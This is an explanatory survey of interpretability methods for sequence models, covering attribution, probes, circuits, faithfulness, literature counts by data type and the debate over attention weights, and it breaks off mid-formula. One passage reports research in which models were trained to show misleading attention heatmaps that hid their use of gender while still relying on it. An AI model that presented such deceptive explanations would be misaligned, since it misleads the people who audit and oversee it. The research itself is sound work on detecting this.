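# Interpreting deep sequence models of text, time series, discrete sequences and video

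## What is a sequence model, and what does it mean to interpret one?

A sequence model is a neural network whose input is an ordered list of elements, such as the words of a sentence, a patient's hourly heart rate readings, the letters of a DNA strand or the frames of a video. These models translate documents, forecast electricity demand, flag patients who are getting worse and recognise actions on video. Like other deep networks, they compute their output using millions or billions of learned numbers, called weights, and nobody wrote down the rule these weights implement. Interpretability research tries to recover that rule, or enough of it to explain why the model produced a given output.

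Much of the early interpretability research concerned images. Shickel and Rashidi (2020) collected the work on ordered data in *Sequential Interpretability* and found 29 studies of text but only one of video.

### Four kinds of ordered data

The data types differ in how much a person can understand from one element alone. Text is the easy case because its elements are words. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, Sawant and Krejčí (2026) use the unfinished sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" to show how a language model picks the next word. A reader knows what "store" means before reading the rest of the sentence.

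A time series is a list of measurements over time, such as an hourly record of an intensive care patient's heart rate, blood pressure and oxygen saturation. Each element in this example is the set of readings for one hour, and the series is multivariate because each element holds several values. A nurse can read a heart rate of 118 by itself, but needs the readings from the surrounding hours to tell whether it is rising or whether it is normal for this patient.

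Discrete sequences are ordered lists of symbols from a fixed set, excluding ordinary text. DNA is the standard example, and the studies in the 2020 review include models that read strings of 101 characters, each an A, C, G or T. Hospital records in the form of diagnosis codes are also discrete sequences. Even an expert can learn nothing from a single G, whereas a single diagnosis code names a disease that any clinician recognises.

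A video clip is a sequence of frames. A person can take in a frame at a glance, but current video models mostly take small blocks of pixels as input, and a block sixteen pixels wide often shows only a patch of colour or an edge.

Readability matters because most explanations end by picking out part of the input. A reader can begin to judge whether the word "John" makes sense as an explanation, but to judge the G at position 57 of a DNA sequence, someone first has to find out what that stretch of DNA does.

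### Recurrent networks and transformers

Until about 2017 the usual sequence model was a recurrent network. It reads one element at a time and keeps a list of numbers, the hidden state, which it updates at every step. Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretation of Time-Series Deep Models*, set out the simplest version, which amounts to

hₜ = σ(U xₜ + V hₜ₋₁ + b)

where xₜ is the new element, hₜ₋₁ is the hidden state from the step before, U, V and b are learned weights, and σ is a fixed nonlinear function. Networks of this form are hard to train on long inputs, because the signal that corrects the weights shrinks as it travels back through the steps. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, adds a second list of numbers, the cell state, and three gates that control it. Each gate is a set of values between 0 and 1 which the network computes afresh at every step. The input gate sets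 how much new material enters the cell state, the forget gate how much of the old survives, and the output gate how much of the result passes into the hidden state. With the forget gate near 1 and the input gate near 0, something stored at hour 3 can still be there at hour 40. The trouble for interpretation is that by the last step whatever is left of the early input sits mixed together in one state, with no direct sign of which hour put what there.

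*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, which processes all positions at once instead of step by step. It splits the input into tokens, the units the model reads, and turns each token into a vector (a list of 512 numbers in the original). It then adds a second vector that encodes the token's position, since otherwise the network could not distinguish different orders of the same tokens. The resulting vectors pass through a stack of layers, each with an attention part and a feed-forward part. In the attention part, several attention heads work in parallel, eight in the original. For every token, each head computes attention weights, which are between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, and mixes information from the tokens in those proportions. In models that predict the next word, a mask blocks attention to later positions. The feed-forward part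 then transforms each position separately, using the same weights everywhere, so information can move between positions only through the heads. The numbers a network computes at any of these internal points for a given input are called its activations.

The transformer is easier to take apart than this may suggest, because each layer adds to the vectors instead of overwriting them. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total at each position the residual stream. Every head and every feed-forward layer reads from the stream and adds its output back, and a last linear map turns the final total into a score for each possible next token. Since that total is the sum of the original token vector and every component's output, a researcher can examine how any single term affected the score. The original token vector's term goes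 straight to the output without passing through any layer, and it tends to capture simple facts about word pairs, for instance that "Obama" often follows "Barack".

A late head's output depends on what earlier heads wrote to the stream, so the terms of the sum are not independent causes. The individual numbers in the stream also need not mean anything on their own, since rotating the whole space and adjusting the weights to match would give a model that behaves identically.

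### What counts as a token

In text, tokens are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, which has about 37,000 entries in the English–German model of Vaswani and colleagues. Measurements and pixels have no such vocabulary, so designers have to define the units themselves.

Ansari, Stella and colleagues (2024) did this for time series in *Chronos* by sorting values into bins. Chronos is a foundation model, a large model trained once on broad data and then used for many tasks. It divides each series by the mean of its absolute values and assigns every result to one of 4,094 equal bins between −15 and 15. For a heart rate that averages 80, a bin is a little over half a beat per minute wide. The series is now a string of symbols, and an ordinary language model can train on it with only its vocabulary size changed. The drawback is that the training objective treats the bins as unrelated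 words, so the model has to learn from the data that bin 2,001 is closer to bin 2,002 than to bin 9.

The alternative is to cut the series into patches, short runs of consecutive values that each become one token. In an example from *Macroeconomic Forecasting with Large Language Models* (2024), the series 4.7, 4.76, 6.8, 7.2, 6.1 with a patch length of three gives two tokens without overlap, or three if neighbouring patches share two values. According to *Timestral* (2026), most modern time-series foundation models use patches without overlap, and *Chronos-2* (2025) switched to patches from bins. Patches are attractive because they shorten the input. Without overlap, a history of L values becomes L/p tokens for patches of length p. *Patch Attention Wisely* (2026) points out that patching only regroups the observations, so any loss of forecasting power must come from the model that follows.

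Video must also be divided into tokens, but in three dimensions. Arnab, Dehghani and colleagues (2021), in *ViViT*, tried cutting each sampled frame into squares, and also cutting the clip into "tubelets", blocks of pixels that span several frames. Tubelets are now common. In the video encoder behind *V-JEPA Hand* (2026), a hand-tracking system, each token covers two frames and a square of 16 by 16 pixels, so a clip of T frames, each H pixels high and W wide, gives (T/2) × (H/16) × (W/16) tokens. Sixteen frames of 224 by 224 pixels give 8 × 14 × 14 = 1,568 tokens, the count in *AV-JEPA* (2026), a model of video with sound. If every token attends to every other, each head in each layer handles about 2.5 million pairs, and doubling the length of the clip quadruples that number.

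These choices limit how detailed explanations can be. A score for each token of a patched series can show which stretch mattered but not which hour within it, and a score for a tubelet cannot distinguish between two frames that the model merged before its first layer. Some methods get finer scores by going back to the raw values, but the model's internal parts still operate on patches and blocks.

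### The families of method

Most methods analyze a trained model without changing its weights. The most familiar ones produce attributions, which are scores for how much each part of the input contributed to one output.

Gradient methods measure how much the output would change if one input value changed slightly. For a model f, the score of element t is the size of the derivative, |∂f/∂xₜ|. Zhao and colleagues describe two refinements. One multiplies the derivative by the input value. The other, integrated gradients, averages the derivative along a path from a baseline (often all zeros) to the real input, then multiplies by the difference between the two. The averaging helps when the output has levelled off. For example, if a heart rate is so high that an alarm is already certain, the gradient at that value is almost zero, even though the heart rate is the reason for the alarm.

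Perturbation methods test whether the output would have changed if part of the input had been different. Shickel and Rashidi describe an example from DeepBind, a model of how proteins bind to DNA and RNA, in which its developers replaced single letters of the sequence and compared the predictions. A popular method called LIME perturbs one input many times and fits a simple linear model to the results. Choosing a replacement for the removed part is difficult, because deleting a word leaves an odd sentence, and setting a heart rate to zero indicates cardiac arrest rather than missing information.

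Relevance propagation divides a model's output score among its inputs. It works backward from the output, layer by layer, splitting each unit's relevance among the units below in proportion to their contributions to it. If a unit with relevance 6 received contributions of 2 and 1, the units that made them get 4 and 2 from it. The total stays the same at every layer, so the relevances of the inputs add up to the output score.

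A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on activations from a layer inside the network to test whether they contain some piece of information, such as whether a sentence is a question or a patient is on a ventilator. A probe's success shows that the information is present at that layer, but not that the model uses it. Sawant and Krejčí stress this limit, as do Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*.

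Finding out whether a model uses a piece of information requires intervening on the model. Ablation removes or neutralises a part, for example by setting one attention head's output to zero, and measures the effect on the model's output. Activation patching is more targeted. A researcher runs the model on the sentence about Mary and John, which it should continue with "Mary", and again with other names, then repeats the first run with one head's activations copied in from the second. If the score for "Mary" falls, that head carried information about the names. Repeated experiments like these can reveal a circuit, a set of connected parts that together carry out one identifiable computation. A null result is harder to interpret. Sawant and Krejčí report a case in which ablating the strongest of several similar heads barely reduced accuracy, because weaker ones took its place.

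Researchers use sparse autoencoders to study what activations are made of. Networks seem to represent far more concepts than they have neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons, so a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary, which may have 32 times as many items as the activation has dimensions. These items are called features, and researchers hope that each matches one recognisable concept. Madsen and colleagues object that a feature may help to reconstruct an activation without corresponding to anything the computation depends on, so features also need to be tested by intervention. Circuits and features are the main subjects of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of research that explains a model by its internal computations and not only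 by the inputs that mattered.

The remaining family of methods builds models whose workings people can read, instead of explaining a model afterwards. The architecture is supposed to show what the model used. RETAIN, an older model that predicts heart failure from clinical codes, has one attention mechanism for time steps and another for the variables within a step. Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs built the much larger language model Steerling-8B. Its average benchmark performance is within roughly 10% of that of open models of similar size that had 2 to 16 times as much training compute. Just before the output, it has a layer of named concepts from a library of over 33,000, plus a channel for whatever the concepts miss. The layer is additive, so the score of each candidate token splits exactly into contributions. The split is exact only as arithmetic, and whether a concept means what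 its label says needs separate evidence.

### One prediction or the whole model

An attribution concerns one output. It may show that the second "John" in the sentence mattered without showing what the model does with repeated names in general. A circuit for repeated names is a claim about the model in general, and that circuit may not have produced this particular answer. Shickel and Rashidi distinguish why a model made a prediction from how it makes predictions, and they sort methods by three goals. Network analysis addresses how the model makes predictions by examining what its weights and units respond to across a whole dataset. Sequential saliency finds which steps of a single input mattered. Multivariate attribution also finds which variables mattered at those steps. For the patient in intensive care, it would identify the blood pressure at hour 14 rather than just the hour.

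This is a useful way to tell methods apart, and it still works fairly well. Probes, activation patching and sparse autoencoders are missing from the review's table of methods, but they fit easily under network analysis. It sorts questions better than techniques, though, because attention appears under two of the goals and, according to the review, relevance propagation can find steps as well as variables. Video fits less well because a frame has no named variables, and the nearest equivalent to "which variable" is "which place in the picture".

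### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation can be convincing and still be wrong about the model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. In their worst case, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a sensible-looking explanation unrelated to what the model computed.

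Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by inspecting it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. They add that an explanation can help people do their jobs without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with this system, even though its highlights would not show how the model reached its predictions. Jacovi and Goldberg hold models that are interpretable by design to the same standard. They would rather ask how faithful a method is, for which model and which inputs, than whether it is faithful at all, because any explanation simpler than the model must leave something out.

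People are probably most tempted to confuse the two when the data is text, because every reader has an opinion about which words ought to matter. Fewer people have such opinions about DNA or a raw sensor signal, which makes this mistake less common but also makes an absurd explanation harder to notice.

Researchers therefore test faithfulness indirectly. Comprehensiveness is how much the output changes when the top-ranked parts of the input are deleted. Sufficiency is how well the output is preserved when only those parts remain. Infidelity is how poorly the explanation's scores match the changes in output caused by perturbing the input. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes all such tests as proxies that rest on different assumptions and may capture different things. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*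 (2026) proves that, for any two of these three measures, there are two explanations of the same output that they rank in opposite orders.

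## How is interpretability research spread across data types?

Shickel and Rashidi tried to cover every kind of ordered data in one review. They found 29 studies of text (about 43 percent), 24 of time series (36 percent), 13 of discrete sequences (19 percent) and one of video (1.5 percent). The total of 67 may slightly overstate the number of separate studies, because some models read two data types and could appear twice. RAIM, for instance, uses both clinical codes and physiological measurements to predict how long intensive care patients will stay. Shickel and Rashidi were surprised to find so little on video, given how widely researchers were already applying deep learning to it.

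Most of the text studies concern translation, sentiment analysis or question answering. Some researchers looked for the passages that most strongly activated single cells in recurrent networks that process text one character at a time, and found cells that tracked quotations. Others calculated how much one phrase contributed to an LSTM's prediction for a whole sentence.

The time-series studies lean towards medicine. In one, a network learned from patients' uric acid levels, and the weights in its first layer detected rising and falling ramps. Other studies use brain recordings, financial data or drivers' GPS traces. With the GPS data, some of the network's neurons responded to changes of speed and others to probable GPS failures. Speech has no group of its own, so the two speech models that Shickel and Rashidi discuss presumably count as time series.

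Among the discrete sequences, hospital codes are the most common, and the rest are mainly DNA and molecules written as strings of characters. To explain a network's predictions about molecules, researchers trained a second network to hide as much of the string as it could without changing the first network's prediction. The patterns in the resulting masks agreed with known chemistry.

### What the 2020 count includes

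The review doesn't give its search terms, databases or inclusion criteria, or list which studies it put in each group. Readers can roughly reconstruct the groups from the papers it discusses, which include 24 on time series, counting the two on speech, and about a dozen on discrete sequences. Both totals fit the published figures.

Shickel and Rashidi's count of 29 text papers holds only under a broad definition of interpretability research. They discuss about 13 text papers for what the papers revealed about a model or a method of explanation, so they must have counted some 15 more. These are probably the papers cited in their short history of attention, which covers the translation model in which Bahdanau and colleagues introduced attention, the transformer of Vaswani and colleagues, and BERT, a widely used language model built on the transformer. The designers of these models mainly wanted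 better performance, and few people would call *Attention Is All You Need*, the transformer paper, a study of interpretability. Shickel and Rashidi presumably included these papers because people read attention weights as explanations.

Without these papers, time series would lead text by about 24 to 13. That reversal isn't settled either, because a stricter rule would also remove some time-series papers.

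GRU-D, for example, uses learned decay terms to handle missing readings, and its designers examined those terms afterwards to see which variables mattered. Three more of the 24 papers come from one group and describe versions of the same idea, training a simpler model to imitate a deep network. The ranking of text and time series in 2020 therefore depends on choices that Shickel and Rashidi did not write down.

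Shickel and Rashidi's own field probably shaped the count as well. At least 11 of the 24 time-series papers use patient data, and about eight of the discrete-sequence papers use clinical codes. Rashidi works in biomedical engineering, and Shickel had built DeepSOFA, one of the intensive care models in the review. Researchers from another field, such as finance or speech, would probably have found different papers and might have put the groups in a different order.

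The review's written claims also have gaps. Shickel and Rashidi wrote that nobody had yet demonstrated the perturbation method LIME on sequential data. A year earlier, Hiley, Preece and Hicks (2019) had noted in *Explainable Deep Learning for Video Recognition Tasks* that LIME already had a version for text.

### The missing video papers

The only video study appears to be a 2014 paper by Andrej Karpathy and colleagues. They trained convolutional networks, which slide small patterns of weights called filters across each frame, to classify video clips. In a small part of the paper, they examined the filters and found that they differed in the colours and frequencies they picked up.

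Hiley and colleagues describe four more papers of this kind. Each introduces a new video network and supports its design with pictures of the network's filters or of the inputs that activated them. Hiley and colleagues remark that explanations of video models often look like an afterthought. If Karpathy's paper should be counted, so should these four.

They also describe four works aimed at explanation. One visualises the filters of a well-known video network at different depths, and another applies relevance propagation to action recognition in compressed video. Saliency Tubes (2019) draws heatmaps through successive frames, and the fourth separates relevance due to motion from relevance due to appearance. Hiley and colleagues knew of no methods besides these last two that were developed solely for video. Yet *Excitation Backprop for RNNs* (2018) had already traced video models' decisions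 to particular places and moments, so even specialists could overlook work in this area.

Adding the five works on explanation would raise video's share from 1 in 67 to 6 in 72, or about 8 percent. Also adding the four design papers would raise it to 10 in 76, or about 13 percent. Both percentages are probably too high, because a search thorough enough to find all these papers would also find more on text and time series. Even with ten papers, video would still come last, behind discrete sequences with 13. The 2020 figure was therefore too low by a factor of perhaps six to ten, but Shickel and Rashidi were right that there was little work on video. Hiley and colleagues, who looked for such work, also called it scarce.

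### Counts with a published search

For *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) searched the titles of papers from twelve large computer science conferences from 2014 to 2020 for words beginning with "explain", "explanat" or "interpret". They found 606 papers, 312 of which introduced a method for explaining a machine learning model. About three quarters of the 312 dealt with neural networks. The paper describes the search in enough detail for others to repeat it.

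Of the papers, 41 percent dealt with images, 31 percent with text, 22 percent with tables, 13 percent with time series and 2 percent with video. The percentages add up to more than 100 because a paper could have several labels. That is roughly 97 papers on text, 41 on time series and between five and seven on video. Text papers outnumber time series papers by more than two to one here, compared with 29 to 24 in the 2020 review. There was no category for discrete sequences, so any papers on DNA or diagnosis codes were counted under other headings.

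The choice of conferences accounts for some of this. ACL, a language conference, supplied 36 of the 361 papers that introduced, applied or evaluated a method, and two computer vision conferences supplied another 44. None of the twelve conferences specialises in medicine, genomics or signal processing. Several of the time-series and DNA papers that Shickel and Rashidi discuss appeared in journals that Nauta and colleagues did not search, such as *Human Brain Mapping*, the *Journal of Neuroscience Methods* and *Nature Biotechnology*.

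Searching the twelve conferences by title also misses papers, including two early works on video. *Excitation Backprop for RNNs* appeared at CVPR, one of the twelve, but its title contains none of the search words. Saliency Tubes has "explanations" in its subtitle, but it appeared at an image-processing conference outside the twelve. For text, the search words would not match *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, the source of the cells that track quotations, or *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*. The search would do even worse on mechanistic interpretability, because researchers in that field often write about circuits or features instead of explanations. It would miss *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* both because of its title and because it was published on a website instead of at a conference.

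### When the architecture decides

*Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (Kibria, Lafond and Arslan, 2025) reviews 55 publications from January 2020 to January 2024 on models that use attention, chiefly those that combine several data types. Language was the most common data type, vision came second and programming code last. Kibria and colleagues regard this as consistent with the findings of Nauta and colleagues, who, however, found more papers on images than on text.

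The inclusion rules probably explain the difference, because they favour language. Kibria and colleagues included models that combine data types, generate sequences, or process one input in several ways. A translation or summarisation system therefore qualifies even if it handles only text, because it generates a sequence, while an ordinary image classifier qualifies only if it processes the image in more than one way.

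The search also required every paper to mention "transformer", which excludes most work on recurrent networks. Its terms for data types include text, language, speech, image and code, but not "video" or "time series". Papers on video could still get in by mentioning vision or images, and papers on time series by mentioning signals. Kibria and colleagues list several dozen datasets for testing explanations, but label only two as containing video, one of driving scenes and one of conversations about filmed scenes. They group time series with tables, reasoning that models represent the two similarly, so their review can't be used to compare time series with video.

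### Healthcare reverses the order

Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) found a very different order of data types in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*. They looked for studies in which people, mostly clinicians, had tried out the explanations of a working AI system. In May 2024 they searched five databases with no date limit, screened more than 8,000 records and kept 82 papers. Tables of patient data appear in 35 of these, images in 27, time series in 12, video in eight, graphs in seven, text in four and audio in one. Text, which led the 2020 count, has half as many papers as video.

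This count covers only tests with users, so it leaves out new methods tested only on a computer. It also includes many systems that are not deep sequence models. Going by the tables in which Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues match papers to data types and kinds of model, seven of the 12 time-series papers and six of the eight video papers used neural networks. None of the four text systems did, nor did the one audio system.

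The counts are so small that a single research group can noticeably change them. Three of the eight video papers come from one line of work, on a system that assesses patients' rehabilitation exercises and takes feedback from physiotherapists. Eight of the 12 time-series papers also count as tabular, because their systems use raw health records and show clinicians how a patient changed over time. If the reviewers had counted those eight only as tabular, time series would have had four papers, half as many as video.

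*A survey on multimodal explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Giovannoni et al., 2026) covers 155 publications from 2018 to 2025 on explaining models that combine data types, and 48 percent of them concern healthcare. A count based on general machine learning conferences can easily miss much of this medical work.

### What holds in every count

Three of the reviews give separate figures for text, time series and video. The percentages for Shickel and Rashidi are shares of their 67 labels, and the others are shares of papers.

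| Review | What it covers | Text | Time series | Video | Time-series papers for each video paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shickel and Rashidi | Deep models of ordered data, no stated search | 43% | 36% | 1.5% | 24 |
| Nauta and colleagues | New explanation methods at 12 conferences, 2014–2020 | 31% | 13% | 2% | about 6 to 8 |
| Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues | Tests with users in healthcare, searched in May 2024 | 5% | 15% | 10% | 1.5 |

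All three reviews found fewer studies of video than of time series. This is the firmest result, because the reviewers worked separately, used different rules and in one case looked at a different kind of study. But the gap in healthcare is only four papers, and it depends on how the reviewers classified health records. The ratio of time series to video studies ranges from 24 to 1 in the 2020 review to 3 to 2. The 2020 review's count of one video study is a poor guide to how much work existed even then.

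Text leads time series by a wide margin at the large conferences but trails it in healthcare. Its lead in the 2020 review probably depends on papers about attention that were not mainly about interpretability. Discrete sequences can hardly be compared, since only Shickel and Rashidi gave them their own category. Audio is also hard to compare, because the healthcare review includes only one audio paper and the 2020 count has no separate figure for it.

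These figures are not enough to judge whether a data type gets less attention than it should, because they don't include the total number of deep learning papers on each data type. If video made up 2 percent of all deep learning research, 2 percent of the work on explanation would be its proportionate share. Shickel and Rashidi had this comparison in mind when they called the lack of video studies surprising, but gave no figure for the amount of deep learning research on video.

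The counts leave out recent work. The conference papers stop in 2020, before most of the work on circuits and sparse autoencoders in language models, and the healthcare search stops in May 2024. Counting papers also gives a video classification paper with a few pictures of filters the same weight as a detailed account of how a model computes its answer. Comparing how well researchers understand each kind of model therefore requires looking at what the studies found.

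## Do attention weights explain what a model did?

Shickel and Rashidi describe attention as perhaps the most widespread way of interpreting models of ordered data, with examples including translation, speech recognition, financial forecasting and hospital records. It is appealing because the model already computes the weights, and they are easy to draw as a heatmap over the input. Researchers have argued since 2019 about whether a large weight means a large influence on the output.

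An attention mechanism gives each element i a score eᵢ, turns the scores into weights with a function called the softmax, and outputs a weighted sum:

αᵢ = exp(eᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(eⱼ)

c = Σᵢ αᵢ vᵢ

Here αᵢ is the attention weight and vᵢ is the value vector, the information that element i supplies. Scores of 2, 0, 1 and 0 give weights of about 0.61, 0.08, 0.22 and 0.08, so the first element would dominate a heatmap. But if its value vector has length 0.1 and the third element's has length 1, the first adds a vector of length 0.06 to the sum and the third adds one of length 0.22. The third element then contributes more than three times as much as the first, even though its weight is only about a third as large.

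### From translation to heatmaps

Attention began as a way to translate long sentences. Earlier neural translators encoded the whole source sentence in one vector, and their quality fell as sentences got longer. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) introduced a model that kept one vector per source word and computed new weights over these vectors for each word of the translation. For models trained on sentences of up to 50 words, this raised the BLEU score (overlap with human translations, on a scale of 0 to 100) from 17.8 to 26.8.

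Bahdanau and colleagues also plotted the weights, and took the plots to show which source positions mattered more for each translated word. When the model translated "European Economic Area" as "zone économique européenne", the weights linked "zone" to "Area" and then moved backwards through the other two words. Many later researchers read attention the same way. But even in this first model, the vector at each position held information about the whole sentence rather than a single word, with an emphasis on nearby words, because it came from a recurrent network that had read the sentence in both directions.

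### RETAIN and exact contributions

Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016), in *RETAIN*, designed their heart failure model to avoid this mixing. It represents a patient's visit j by a vector vⱼ that is simply the sum of the learned vectors uₖ of the diagnosis, medication and procedure codes recorded there, with no information from other visits. Two recurrent networks then read the visits from the latest to the earliest. One produces a single weight αⱼ for each visit. The other produces βⱼ, a list of numbers between −1 and 1 that scales each dimension of the visit's vector separately. The model's score for heart failure is

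score = b + w · Σⱼ αⱼ (βⱼ ⊙ vⱼ)

where w and b are learned and ⊙ multiplies two lists element by element. Now write vⱼ as Σₖ xⱼₖ uₖ, with xⱼₖ equal to 1 if visit j contains code k and 0 otherwise. Everything outside the attentions is linear, so the sums can move to the front:

score = b + Σⱼ Σₖ xⱼₖ αⱼ w · (βⱼ ⊙ uₖ)

Each term belongs to one code at one visit, and the terms plus b add up exactly to the score. If the vectors had only one dimension, a visit weight of 0.5, a β of 0.8, a code vector of 2 and an output weight of 1.5 would give a contribution of 1.2. With a β of −0.8, the contribution would be −1.2, so a code can count against heart failure, which a softmax weight alone cannot show. The contributions do not add up to the predicted risk, because a nonlinear function converts the score into the risk.

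This barely reduced accuracy. Choi and colleagues tested RETAIN on patients drawn from 3,884 heart failure cases and 28,903 controls. The model ranked a random case above a random control 87 percent of the time, the same as an ordinary recurrent network and better than logistic regression at 79 percent. For one patient with a predicted risk of 24.7 percent, recent codes for heart disease contributed a lot to the prediction, while old codes for skin problems contributed little.

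The sum is exact only if the attention weights stay fixed, but they change with the input. Choi and colleagues fed the same patient's visits to the model in reverse order, and the predicted risk fell to 9.0 percent. The visit vectors do not depend on order, so the entire drop came from changes in α and β. A code can therefore affect the prediction by changing the weights on other codes, and its own contribution does not include that effect.

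Choi and colleagues chose the reverse reading order partly to imitate doctors, who start with recent visits. The order may not matter much elsewhere, since *Enhancing the Interpretability of Deep Models in Heathcare Through Attention* (2020) adapted RETAIN to forecast blood glucose and found no apparent benefit from reading in reverse.

### Is attention an explanation?

Most models with attention have no such additive form, and people treat their raw weights as explanations. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that if this practice is sound, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to different outputs. Their main models were bidirectional LSTMs followed by one attention layer. The tasks included classifying the sentiment of film reviews, answering questions and detecting diabetes from hospital discharge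 summaries.

They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated. Between attention and gradients, τ averaged 0.37 on film reviews from the IMDb website. Ignoring ties, that means the two methods put about 69 of every 100 pairs of words in the same order, compared with 50 by chance. On posts about baseball and hockey, τ was only about 0.1. Gradients and the effect of deleting words one at a time generally agreed with each other better than either agreed with attention.

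These results undermine the claim that attention ranks words as other methods do. They don't show which ranking is right, and Jain and Wallace acknowledge that gradients are not a gold standard and that many irrelevant words could lower τ. But when they replaced the LSTM with a network that processes each word separately, τ on the film reviews rose to about 0.65. The LSTM's mixing of information from different words would explain this difference more easily than noise from irrelevant words would.

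They also changed the attention weights while keeping the rest of the trained model fixed. Shuffling the weights often barely changed the output. They then searched, for each input separately, for weights as different as possible from the originals that kept the output within 0.01 of its original value in the classification tasks. In one negative film review, the original weights were concentrated on "waste" and the substitute weights on "was", but the prediction was the same. The diabetes task was an exception. When the model predicted that a patient had the disease, changing the weights did change the output, probably because a few words in the summary were decisive.

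This refutes the idea that only one heatmap is compatible with the output. It is weaker evidence about the weights the model actually used, since the model would never have produced most of the substitute weights.

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) used an easier test. They asked only whether the weights rank the vectors entering the attention layer by importance, regardless of which words those vectors came from. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and checked whether the predicted class changed. Removing the largest weight usually had more effect than removing a random one, but in the vast majority of cases the prediction stayed the same.

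They then removed vectors in ranked order, highest first, until the prediction changed. A better ranking should need fewer removals. Ranking by attention usually needed fewer than a random order but often more than ranking by gradients. In every model that mixed information between positions before the attention layer, the test inputs where gradients needed fewer removals outnumbered those where attention did by at least 1.6 to 1. So the vectors with the highest weights are often not the smallest set that a decision depends on, even at the attention layer itself. In models with no mixing beforehand, attention did about as well as gradients or better.

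*Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (2021) similarly found that attention tracked the importance of the intermediate vectors better than that of the input words in every model tested.

### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the low correlations but not the argument from substitute weights. Jain and Wallace had found new weights separately for each input, without using the network that normally computes them. When the output is a single yes-or-no score and a review has about 179 words, a great many sets of weights can produce the same score. Wiegreffe and Pinter also found that some of the tasks hardly need attention, so it is unsurprising that substitute weights leave the output unchanged on those tasks. On news articles, giving every word equal weight lowered the F1 score, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1, only from 0.964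 to 0.960.

Next they trained new models to match the original model's predictions while making their attention as different from the original's as possible. This partly worked. On the IMDb reviews, one such model had clearly different attention and an F1 of 0.906, against 0.902 for the original. But attention could not change as much as Jain and Wallace's separate searches had suggested without making the predictions match less closely. The exception was SST, a set of single sentences from film reviews, where attention could change almost freely.

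Their most telling experiment passed attention weights to a simpler network that sees each word without its neighbours. If the weights are arbitrary, they should be useless to another model. These are its F1 scores:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST sentences | IMDb reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
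| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Model trained to differ | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The LSTM's weights helped on all four tasks, while the weights made deliberately different from them did badly on three. On the anaemia task the two sets were more alike, which may be why both worked. Wiegreffe and Pinter refute the claim that trained attention is arbitrary, but they do not show that it is faithful, and they warn against treating it as the only true account of a decision.

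Later work gives some support to both sides. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) argues that a model forced to copy the original's predictions, including its mistakes, will tend to learn similar attention, so the search for alternatives was too narrow. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022), however, tried the same training on question answering and inference tasks and could not produce different attention. The ability to swap attention weights without changing predictions may depend heavily on the task being simple classification.

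### Low attention on words the model uses

People also use attention heatmaps as evidence that a model ignored something, such as a job applicant's gender. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) showed in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* that this is unsafe. They built a task in which models had to tell surgeons from other physicians by short biographies, using data in which gender was a strong clue. An LSTM with ordinary attention placed about 50 percent of its attention weight on words such as "she" and "Mr". After training that discouraged attention to those words, the share fell below 0.1 percent, but accuracy stayed at 96.4 percent. Accuracy without access to the gender words was 93.3 percent, so the retrained model was still using them.

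Three graduate students then judged highlighted biographies. They thought gender had influenced 66 percent of the predictions when the highlights showed the original attention, and none when they showed the altered attention. They rated the altered highlights almost as trustworthy as the originals (2.67 against 3.00 on a four-point scale).

Pruthi and colleagues also used a simpler task, identifying gender from pronouns, to work out how the information got through. In the LSTM, the information had moved to neighbouring positions before the attention layer, so the model still classified over 99 percent of biographies correctly when the weights on the pronouns were set to exactly zero. A model without recurrent connections could not move information between positions, and its accuracy fell to about 50 percent in the same test. During training, its vectors for the pronouns had grown longer,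 which made up for their tiny weights, as in the example with lengths of 0.1 and 1.

The result matters even if ordinary developers never train models this way. It shows that a model can use an input despite giving it a low attention weight, and information can move between positions in any recurrent network or transformer.

### Correcting the raw weights

Two well-known repairs each address one of these routes. Weighting by vector norms addresses length by replacing αᵢ with ‖αᵢvᵢ‖, the length of what element i adds to the sum, where vᵢ includes the head's output transformation. In the opening example this gives 0.06 and 0.22 and ranks the third element first. It would also reveal the long pronoun vectors in the model without recurrent connections. It would not reveal the LSTM's use of the pronouns, because the LSTM had already moved that information to other positions.

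Attention rollout deals with movement between positions in a transformer. By the second layer each position holds a mixture of several tokens, so a weight on position 5 is no longer a weight on token 5. Rollout averages the heads of each layer into one table of weights A. It then allows for the residual stream, which carries each token's own vector forward, and multiplies the tables of all L layers:

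Â = ½A + ½I

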